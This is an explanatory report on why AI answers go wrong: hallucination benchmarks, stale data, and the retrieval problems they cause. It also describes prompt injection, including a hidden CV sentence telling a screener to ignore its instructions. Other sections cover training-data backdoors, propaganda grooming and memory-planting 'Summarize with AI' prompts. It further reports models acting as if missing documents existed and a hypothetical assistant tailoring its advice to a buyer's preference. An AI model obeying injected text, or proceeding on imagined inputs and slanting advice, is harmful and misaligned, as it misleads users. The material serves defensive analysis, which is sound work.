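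If only the defined answer counts as correct, the theorem still holds for a model that responds "I don't know", because that response is also a failure. But the failure is a missing answer, not a false statement presented as fact. If abstaining is allowed, a model can avoid every falsehood by always abstaining, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out. The paper therefore examines how large a class of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it never states a falsehood. In computability theory, there are pairs of sets that no program can completely separate. If the questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no" form such a pair, a program that never gets one wrong must leave some unanswered.

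OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model that abstains more often answers fewer questions. A legal research tool that declined nine questions in ten might never have given Feldman a false citation, but he would presumably have stopped using it.

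### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

A model can also fail to abstain because of how it works internally. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude has circuits that make it decline questions by default. When Claude has enough information about the subject, other activity inhibits these circuits and it answers. Hallucinations occurred when the circuits were inhibited at the wrong time. For example, Claude might recognise a person's name but have little information about that person. Recognising the name was enough to inhibit the circuits, and Claude produced plausible but untrue details.

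The finding concerns one company's models and may not hold for others. If it does, half-familiar subjects are riskier than wholly unknown ones. "Himmelstein", the real case that Feldman's brief miscited, would be a half-familiar subject, though nobody has examined what happened inside the tools he used.

Many models still give false answers about subjects they know nothing about. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented bacterial species. Although the prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species, 33.6% of the responses assigned the species to a group. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, a small model, to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so size alone does not explain the differences. A test that uses only invented names is limited, because a model that answered "NA" for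 every species, real or not, would get a perfect score.

### How often current models guess

A published "hallucination rate" can mean several things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from a company that tests AI models independently, had 6,000 questions in its original version, on subjects including law, health and business. It reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
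- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, according to Artificial Analysis. The commentator karozieminski reported that its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, but warned that this did not mean GPT-5.5 was wrong 86% of the time. The rate covers only the 43% of questions that it failed to answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or 37% of all questions, and subtracting 37 from 57 gives the net score of 20.

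As of November 2026, the newer *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from Artificial Analysis allows the same comparison for two leading models. Its page lists both models' net scores, Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate and Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy. The other figures are calculated from these, with some rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
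| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon makes far fewer errors, so which is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Carbon would score around 45 and Fable 5.1 close to zero. Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a correct answer. Neither model was told of such a penalty, and Fable 5.1 might abstain more if it were.

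A low hallucination rate is not sufficient either. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that evidently refused almost every question it could not answer. In the November figures, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it can have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly.

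Hallucination rates have fallen quickly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and the best net score was 4.8. Easier questions can't explain the rise in the best net score to 54, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

Developers report similar results from their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes its tests of the model, includes a set of difficult factual questions called 100Q-Hard. The model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of that part of the card. It answered the remaining 27% incorrectly. So when the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time instead of saying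 it was unsure. It could not search the web in this test, and a product that can should do better.

### What retrieval changes

Retrieval helps because the model can copy or summarise a passage that contains the missing fact. In OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.2 generation, up to 5.8% of responses contained incorrect information with browsing on, and 10.9% with browsing off.

The remaining errors have several causes. A search may find nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary grading still rewards a guess in that case. A search also doesn't help much with a miscalculation. The model may also proceed as if it had material it never received. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 with prompts that referred to missing context, such as an unattached document, and the model handled 91.8% of them properly. It handled 89.5% properly when the prompt asked for an unavailable tool. In the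 other cases, roughly one in ten, it carried on as though the document or tool were there.

Legal research tools were an early test of retrieval because their makers had large collections of real cases for them to search. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval, but they still hallucinated on a substantial share of the questions. The researchers also counted answers that cited a real source for something it did not support. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases, because a lawyer who checks only that the source exists will miss them.

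A newer test, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, examines whole pieces of legal work. Artificial Analysis runs it with the legal AI company Harvey, giving agents 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice and checking each finished document against the source files. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This makes it risky for an agent to include a doubtful detail. But an agent that hands in nothing presumably gets no credit either, so an agent with no sound answer still loses nothing by guessing.

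## What happens when the information is out of date?

Stale information was once correct but no longer is. For four decades *Chevron* was the leading US precedent on how far courts should defer to federal agencies, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. A citation to *Chevron* still leads to a real case with a correct volume and page, so a lawyer who checks only those details will not learn that it was overruled.

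Suppose a buyer asks an AI assistant what a supplier charges for a pump, and the assistant gives last year's price. The old price can come from four places:

- The model learned it in training, and the training data ends before the price changed.
- Retrieval fetched an old price list.
- The software reused a note from an earlier session or a saved copy of an earlier tool result. (Someone can also plant a false note deliberately, but an honest one goes out of date by itself.)
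- The price was right when an agent looked it up, and it changed before the agent placed the order.

### Where the training data really ends

Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but what the model learned may fit an earlier date better. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated this effective cutoff from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. For a text of n tokens it is

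exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

so it is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that are actually there. They took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month with the lowest perplexity. RedPajamas, an open model, had a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in its training data, yet it fitted the versions of mid-2019 best.

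The training data was public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. Web crawls from 2023 contain a lot of text from earlier years, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and duplicate filters miss many near-identical copies. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajamas' data were versions from before 2023, so the older wording was more common than the newer.

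Newer models' measured knowledge cutoffs are closer to their stated ones. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave models 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts from each month, without any search. Accuracy drops as the facts become more recent, and the measured cutoff is the first month at the lower level.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
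| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The decline can be gradual. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached the lower level eight months later. The date also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August for economic data and policy. Google gives January 2025 as the limit of Gemini's knowledge in some fields.

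Knowledge from after a model's stated cutoff does little harm to decisions, though it can spoil a test of forecasting. It is worse when the model's knowledge ends before the stated cutoff. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on dated US financial facts fell to about chance for dates after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. The model still claimed to know such facts for dates up to early 2023, so asking it would not have revealed the gap. The test covered exact monthly figures and closing prices, and the model may well have known the main events of a later period. GPT-5's measured cutoff matched its stated one.

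A model may also have learned of a change and still answer as if it had not happened. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province certain old addresses were in. When the question mentioned the reform, at least 20 models gave the new province for half or more of the addresses in merged provinces. Without that mention, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month raised this to as much as 100%, depending on the model. The plain question contained the old province's name, which may have encouraged some models to repeat it.

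### When the context and the training disagree

A standard language model's training and the text it reads both influence the same next-token probabilities, and the model has no separate step for checking which is newer. In recent experiments, the text often prevailed. This is the purpose of retrieval, but it also means that an outdated document can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

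Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often an outdated document makes a model change a correct answer to a wrong one. Their title, *Stale-Document Poisoning*, borrows "poisoning" from security, but no attacker planted these documents. They collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each with the old answer, the current answer and official sources for both. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, then added one outdated document to the context and asked again.

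With a neutral heading and no instruction, the outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over what they had learned, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Developers have a reason to write such instructions, since they want answers to come from the company's documents. The models followed matching up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so they could evidently use a document but were bad at judging when not to.

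An outdated document can mislead even a well-informed model. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without retrieval, yet it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document. That figure may come from prompts that instructed the model to follow the document, so it is not comparable with the 30% and 37%.

The current document is often in the context too. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built questions from facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. They tested three models on 10,000 of these questions. They gave the models the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and told them to prefer the newest information. The table gives results for two of the models with seven passages in the context. Those models' remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

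| Passages in the context | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One current, six irrelevant | 93% right, 5% wrong | 75% right, 5% wrong |
| One current, one outdated, five irrelevant, most relevant first | 80% right, 16% wrong | 54% right, 21% wrong |
| The same, newest first | 86% right, 11% wrong | 38% right, 41% wrong |
| The same, newest last | 73% right, 22% wrong | 60% right, 16% wrong |

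Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one roughly tripled Llama's errors and quadrupled Qwen's. The order of the passages also affected the two models in opposite ways, so a developer who tunes the order for one model may make another worse.

Newer models seem to choose better when given both the old and new versions. Phan and Nguyen gave models old and new passages about the Vietnamese reform. Five models that already had information about the reform, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave outdated answers 0–5% of the time, compared with 14–30% for small models without that information. The five also differ from the small models in size or developer, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap. In the GPT-5.5 test, by contrast, the context contained only the old document.

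### Longer contexts and longer tasks

A long context can make the right passage harder to use even if nothing in it is out of date. Language models of the usual kind contain attention heads, components that compute a weight for every token they draw on, and each head's weights add up to 1. If one relevant token scores higher than n other tokens by a margin g, its weight is

e^g / (e^g + n).

With a margin of g = 5, the relevant token gets about 13% of the weight among 1,000 others, but only 0.15% among 100,000. The margin would have to grow by ln 100, or about 4.6, for the token to keep its 13%. This is not a fixed limit, because training can produce larger margins and a model has many heads. But the drop in weight shows why a model that finds a clause in a two-page contract may miss it in a folder of contracts.

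A longer context is also more likely to contain several versions of the same fact. In the HoH experiments, increasing the number of irrelevant passages from two to six lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by less than half a percentage point when no outdated passage was present. But with an outdated passage present, adding five irrelevant ones raised the model's share of wrong answers from 10% to 16%. The experiments used models from 2024 and at most seven passages, so they don't show how large the loss would be for current models reading hundreds of pages. An organisation that relies on such long contexts would have to test its own model at the length it uses.

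Agents accumulate both current and outdated information as they work. An agent that has checked a price thirty times may have thirty prices in its context, and only the last can be trusted. If the software deletes old results to save space, a summary may keep the price but omit when it was checked. Saved memories have the same problem. The note "The supplier delivers in two weeks" was accurate in March, but an agent reading it in November can't tell from the wording that it is eight months old.

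### Why a signature doesn't help

A superseded price list still has a valid signature, so the signature doesn't show that the list is out of date. Checksums, which Schneier on Security lists among the tools of integrity, don't show this either. A checksum is a short number that software calculates from a file's contents, and any accidental change to the file will almost certainly change the number. If a file should have been updated but wasn't, its checksum stays the same.

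Security protocols also need freshness, because an attacker can otherwise replay a genuine message. Suppose a supplier has moved to a new bank, and a former partner still controls the old account. The partner could resend a signed letter in which the supplier gave the old account number, and the signature would still be valid. As a common defence, the buyer sends a new random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the supplier includes it in the signed reply. An old reply contains the wrong nonce, so the buyer can reject it. Protocols also use timestamps, which require accurate clocks, and counters, which require both sides to remember the last value.

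A signed reply with the right nonce can still contain outdated information, because these checks only establish that the message is recent. For example, a supplier's server can sign a reply this morning using a price from a table that nobody has updated since March.

According to Schneier on Security, the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada affected 55 million people and caused more than $6 billion in damage when a control-room process failed to refresh properly. A blackout on that scale presumably had other causes too. But a display that has stopped refreshing is dangerous because its readings were correct when they arrived, and it looks just like the display of a grid where nothing is changing. A common safeguard is a heartbeat, a signal that the source sends at regular intervals even when there is no new data, so that a missing signal sets off an alarm. An AI tool that returns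 its last saved result when the source is offline needs a similar safeguard.

### What date labels can and cannot do

Database designers distinguish valid time, the period in which a fact holds in the world, from transaction time, when somebody recorded it. Suppose a supplier cuts its price on 1 March and a clerk enters the new price on 10 March. A buyer who asks on 5 March gets the old price, even though the system reports its records accurately. If the database keeps both times, an auditor can later establish both the actual price on 5 March and the price the buyer could have seen that day.

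A document usually has only one date, which often doesn't show when its information was correct. Vietnam adopted its provincial reform on 12 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. A page from 20 June that lists 63 provinces was correct for another ten days. A hotel's page "last modified" in October may still give the old address if someone only replaced a photograph.

To test how models use dates, Ahmed and colleagues gave them the old document and the same question for each of 50 reversals, changing only the date on which the model had to answer, from before the reversal to after it. Large models should have switched to the current answer, but dates alone had only a small effect. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47, or in all 50 when the information was in a small table. Smaller models improved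 less. For large models, then, a "valid until" label is much more useful than a publication date.

A document's author rarely knows when it will stop being valid. Nobody could have said in advance when *Chevron* would be overruled. So when a new document replaces an old one, someone has to go back and mark the old one as superseded.

Where today's date appears also matters. Phan and Nguyen put it in the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a conversation, and asked models questions about 80 addresses without naming the old province. Ten of 12 models gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers when reasoning was off. When reasoning was on and the question itself included an "as of" date, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Both results come from single runs added after the main experiment.

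Search software can use dates to favour recent documents before the model reads anything, but this can also push good older documents down the results. In Ouyang and colleagues' test search engine, favouring recent documents cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but also cut the share with a current one from 87% to 70%. Ahmed and colleagues found that a ranking that combined date and relevance prevented some errors when the dates were accurate, but could favour outdated documents when the dates were wrong.

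A system also has to recognise when the answer to a question may change over time. *LLMLagBench* (2025) warns that models with search may fail to do this when the question doesn't mention time, as most questions about a drug's recommended use don't.

### How often to refresh a record

If facts of some kind change at a constant rate λ, one can calculate how often to check them. In a short time dt, a fact that still holds has a chance λ·dt of changing. The probability P(t) that it has held since the last check then satisfies dP/dt = −λP with P(0) = 1, which gives

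P(t) = exp(−λt).

Suppose a purchasing department follows 200 prices for six months and counts 120 changes. That is 120 changes in 1,200 price-months, so the rate of change, λ, is about 0.1 per month. A price from one month ago has a 90% chance of still being current, and one from ten months ago has a 37% chance.

A record is oldest just before its next refresh. To keep P at or above a target p even then, the interval T must satisfy

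T ≤ −ln(p)/λ.

For p = 95% this gives 0.51 months, or about 16 days, and for 99% about three days. If prices only need to be current 95% of the time on average, the department can wait about twice as long, because most questions arrive well before the interval ends. But an estimate that depends on ten independent prices holds only if none of them has changed. The probability of that is exp(−10λt), so the 16 days shrink to about a day and a half.

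The same formula applies to changes that happen while an agent is working. If an agent orders 40 minutes after looking up a price that changes at a rate of 0.1 per month, the price is very unlikely to have changed. But if seats on a popular flight change price every two hours on average, the chance of a change within 40 minutes is 28%. The agent should check the price again immediately before it pays, or place an order that goes through only at the price it saw.

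The assumption of a constant rate fails in several common situations. Many facts change on a schedule, such as tax rates at the start of a year, and are best checked just after the scheduled date. Rates also differ within a group. If half the department's prices change at 0.19 per month and half at 0.01, the average is still 0.1, but after 16 days only about 91% of the fast half are still correct, while the slow half hardly needs checking. Facts can also change together. In Vietnam, 52 of the 63 provinces merged on the same day, although an estimate of λ from the preceding years would have been very low and implied a refresh interval of years.

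## What happens when someone manipulates what the AI reads?

People can plant false information, or instructions, where an AI system will read them. Suppose a recruiter asks an AI system to assess whether each CV meets the requirements of a job, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV that tells the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview. This is called a prompt injection, and it succeeds if the system complies. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, its technical director for platforms research.

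### One stream of text

Websites had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Carelessly written programs inserted a visitor's text directly into a query, so a visitor could type SQL and the database would run it. The fix was the parameterised query, in which the program sends the visitor's text separately from the query and the database never interprets that text as a command. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

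A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens, and computes the probability of the next token from the whole sequence. Nothing in that calculation marks some tokens as commands and others as data. Training can make a model more likely to follow the developer's wording than the candidate's, but this learned tendency can fail on wording that the training didn't cover.

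David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever completely fix prompt injection. Current approaches try to detect injected text, train models to give the real instructions priority, or highlight which parts of the context are data. He argues that they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. His argument is about how today's models work, so it doesn't rule out designing a model that does separate instructions from data.

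### Redirecting the model or misinforming it

Suppose a buyer asks an AI assistant to compare two pump makers. The first maker's website contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to recommend its pumps. The second maker's website lists a ten-year lifespan for its pumps, but they last five years.

The hidden sentence redirects the model away from the buyer's task. This breaks a clear rule, that web pages may not give the model instructions, even if nobody can enforce the rule perfectly. The false lifespan breaks no such rule, because the assistant is doing what the buyer asked when it reads the page and reports what it found. A filter that blocked every claim of a ten-year life would also block the claim of an honest maker whose pumps do last that long. Blocking only the false claim would require knowing how long the pumps last, which is what the buyer wanted to find out.

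Eliminating hallucination would not be enough, because a model could summarise its sources perfectly and still give the buyer a false answer if those sources are false.

### Training data

Poisoning means planting false or manipulative material where a model will train on it, retrieve it or remember it. Earlier research on poisoning a model's initial training assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Large models would then be harder to poison, because they train on so much text that the attacker would have to plant a huge number of documents to reach even a small percentage.

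In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained the larger models on more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the models still wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

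For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, the share used in an earlier experiment, they would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training. The absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and a hundred times more clean data made little difference.

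Making a model produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase is different from giving it a false belief about the world. The trigger phrase has no competition in the training data, whereas a lie about a well-known company competes with every accurate page about that company. Planting the lie would presumably take more documents, though perhaps not many more if the company is obscure. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, therefore goes further than the result supports when it states that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model of any size.

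Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) would survive the further training that turns a base model into a product. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

If a backdoor survives, ordinary testing is unlikely to find it, because the model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger. A constant slant is easier to catch, which is why Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model.

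### The open web

An attacker who targets web search can influence an AI's answers without waiting for the next training run. The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 active pro-Kremlin websites that present themselves as news outlets. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suspected "grooming", or flooding the web with false claims so that AI systems will pick them up.

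*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputes both the figure and the explanation. It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 the researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts about known Kremlin claims, running each prompt on each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

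The citations came from narrow questions. NewsGuard's own prompts produced 14 of them, and prompts the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories produced 20. The article attributes the citations to data voids, which are subjects on which a search finds little reliable material, so the chatbot uses whatever it finds.

The two explanations are compatible, though. Someone who invents a story about a secret laboratory creates a subject that no reputable outlet has covered, and the article acknowledges that people can create voids on purpose. Its point that ordinary users seldom ask such specific questions is also less reassuring for a decision-maker than it seems. For example, a buyer who asks whether a small foreign supplier pays its debts is asking a specific question about a poorly covered subject.

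Later tests gave mixed results:

- Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, a NewsGuard audit, asked the free version of Claude about ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods, each in a neutral and a leading form. It repeated the falsehood in 3 of 20 answers. They see a sharp deterioration since earlier audits, but 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 38%.
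- The British think tank Demos tested five models in three languages on 50 narratives from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, about 17% of the answers used the organisation's material in a way that could spread it, and 52% rejected the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) puts the number of answers at 3,000, which makes this much the largest of these tests. But OpenAI replied that the model of its that Demos tested was no longer in use and had never been part of ChatGPT.
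- The German broadcaster NDR found chatbots citing the Pravda network in 2 of 30 queries, as Centrum.cz reports.
- For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots did surprisingly well, while some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution.

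These rates can't be averaged because each group chose its own questions and its own definition of failure. Many of the questions also concern falsehoods that fact-checkers had already exposed. A chatbot with web search could find those rebuttals, but there is probably no online rebuttal of a lie about a small supplier.

### A company's own documents

A company can avoid the Pravda network by letting its AI search only an internal collection of documents. But outsiders write many of those documents, including CVs, invoices, brochures and complaints.

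The size of the collection offers little protection, because one planted document among a million only has to match one question well for retrieval to pick it. A single document can then be enough to overturn a correct answer, as Ahmed and colleagues found with outdated official guidance. The same text would have had the same effect if someone had planted it, though an invented document might be less convincing.

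### An assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to get themselves into AI assistants' memories. Their websites or emails included a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft counted 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products.

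If the assistant saves the note, it keeps affecting the assistant's answers after the user leaves the page. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance director who clicks such a button on a blog and, weeks later, asks the same assistant to compare cloud providers for a contract worth millions. The planted sentence, which first redirected the assistant, is by then part of its context and misinforms it by looking like one of the director's own preferences.

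The 50 prompts are attempts, so they don't establish how often an assistant saved the note or how often a saved note changed a recommendation. Microsoft adds that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. A poisoned memory is also easier to remove than a poisoned training document, because most assistants let users read their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. But users have to think to check, and the note may look harmless.

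### Why agents are more exposed

An agent reads untrusted material repeatedly before it finishes a task. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan analyse this with a model that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. A pilot observes the situation, orients himself by fitting the observation into what he already knows, decides, acts, and starts again. The pilot who completes this loop faster acts on newer information than his opponent.

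Boyd's pilots could mostly rely on their observations because radar returns follow the laws of physics, though Schneier and Raghavan concede that stealth and jamming could still fool them. An AI agent observes the world through web pages, documents and tools that an adversary may control and use to make any claim. It orients itself with a model that someone may have poisoned months or years earlier. Speed is then no defence, because the adversary supplies the observations and a faster loop leaves less time to check them. The developer can't simply shut the adversary out, because web access makes the agent useful.

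The damage can also persist. If the software summarises a long conversation to save space, the summary may include the injected text. Deleting the conversation removes that text, but also removes information the agent needs. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that an agent can be two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

They assert this trade-off more than they demonstrate it, and their description of today's agents as systems that trust everything goes too far. In the audits of Kremlin propaganda, the chatbots usually didn't support the false claims. But even a small failure rate grows quickly in a loop. If each hostile page has a 1% chance of misleading an agent, and the agent meets 50 such pages, the chance that at least one succeeds is

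1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%.

This assumes that the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better.

David C proposes limiting what a misled system can do. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to any tool the company wouldn't give a stranger. This works like Biba's low-water mark policy and has the same limit, since the buyer who reads a manipulated comparison of pumps still has full authority to sign the contract.

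### Checking who wrote it

One way to protect the answer itself against impersonation is to confirm that each document comes from its apparent author. In the NewsGuard audit, Claude repeated a false claim that the French magazine Le Point had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers deserted after medical treatment in France. The claim came from a fake video with the magazine's logo, and Claude cited a Pravda site for it. A search of Le Point's website would have found no such report.

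Authentication doesn't protect against authors who lie under their own names. It would correctly confirm that a Pravda site published its own articles and that the pump maker wrote the claim that its pumps last ten years.

A company can go further and let its AI read only publishers it trusts. But a publisher's reputation is only a rough guide to whether any single statement is true. When Claude repeated a false figure of 450 Ukrainians dying each month at the Tisza river, one of the pages it linked to was a 2024 article by the Russian state-funded outlet RT. That article gave the number of deaths at the river as 45, which was accurate at the time. A short list of approved publishers may also leave out the only ones that have written about a small supplier.

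### Keeping instructions and data apart

Developers can mark outside text with special tags and train models not to follow instructions in it. David C recommends these measures because they make attacks harder, but he warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He puts more trust in ordinary code that limits the system's actions whatever the model produces.

In one such design, a model reads the supplier's web page but can pass on only a completed form, with a number for the price and a date for delivery. An ordinary program rejects anything else, so an injected sentence can't reach the part of the system that places orders. The program would still accept a false price, so even a complete separation of instructions from data would leave the buyer exposed to false evidence.

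### One answer per document

Another defence is to have the model read each document separately and then compare the answers. Suppose a buyer asks whether a supplier holds a certain safety certificate, and a search returns ten documents. If the model reads all ten together, an instruction hidden in one can affect how it treats the other nine. Instead, the software can run the model ten times, with one document each time, and accept only "yes", "no" or "not stated" as an answer. An ordinary program then counts the answers, so a planted document can corrupt only its own.

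If the supplier has no certificate, all ten documents address the question, and the model reads each one correctly, then k false documents produce a vote of 10 − k for the truth and k for the lie. The truth wins if 10 − k > k, so a majority vote can tolerate up to four false documents. Five produce a tie, and six produce the wrong answer.

Real searches leave less room. Perhaps six documents support the truth before any attack, one contradicts it by mistake, and three don't mention the certificate. The truth then leads by a margin m of 6 − 1 = 5 votes. Each time an attacker replaces a true document with a false one, the truth loses a vote and the lie gains one, so the margin shrinks by 2. The truth still wins after k replacements if

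2k < m,

which here means at most two.

The defence fails when the attacker can publish many copies of the same lie, because nothing then keeps k small. The false figure about the Tisza river appeared on 11 sites of the Pravda network, enough to fill all ten places in the search results. In 2025, NewsGuard counted 6.3 million articles from the network repeating 115 false claims, an average of about 55,000 per claim.

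Copies shouldn't count as separate votes, because they add no evidence. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, and each source is right 60% of the time. If ten independent sources all answer "yes", the odds in favour of "yes" are

(0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1,

which is a probability of about 98%. If nine of them merely copied the first, the probability is still 60%.

The software could therefore group documents by origin and give each group one vote. If six of the ten documents come from one network and the other four come from separate honest publishers, the result changes from 6–4 for the lie to 4–1 for the truth. But the software has to recognise the network first, and the Pravda sites pose as separate outlets. Duplicate filters miss many copies of Wikipedia articles even when nobody has tried to disguise them, and a language model can reword an article at almost no cost.

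Voting has other drawbacks too. Ten runs are slower than one, and some questions can't be answered from any single document, for example when one gives the price of a pump and another the cost of shipping it. A majority can also be wrong without an attacker. If the supplier lost its certificate last week, nine older pages may outvote the one current notice. For a question like this, the buyer would do better to ask the body that issues the certificates.

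## Does the stated reasoning support the answer?

An AI system's explanation can fail in three ways. The steps may not follow from one another, a premise may be false, or the steps may not be what led the system to its answer. Suppose a buyer mentions that the company would like to stay with supplier A and asks an assistant to compare A with supplier B. The assistant replies that A charges $900 per pump, B charges $1,000 and the pumps are otherwise alike, so A is the better choice.

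The conclusion follows from the premises, but one premise is false because A raised its price to $1,100 last month. The price comparison also did not produce the recommendation. If the buyer had said that the company wanted to switch to B, the assistant would have recommended B and explained that B delivers sooner. An up-to-date price list would correct the false premise, but the assistant would still lean towards whichever option the buyer prefers.

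Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. It is not one of the five conditions for epistemic integrity. A buyer who can check the whole argument doesn't need it, just as a reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Faithfulness matters for the things the buyer can't check, such as whether the assistant left out a consideration that favours B or would judge the next supplier by the same standard.

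Most tests of faithfulness examine the chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate reasoning that many models write before the final answer. This reasoning can affect the answer but is not guaranteed to.

### Planting a hint

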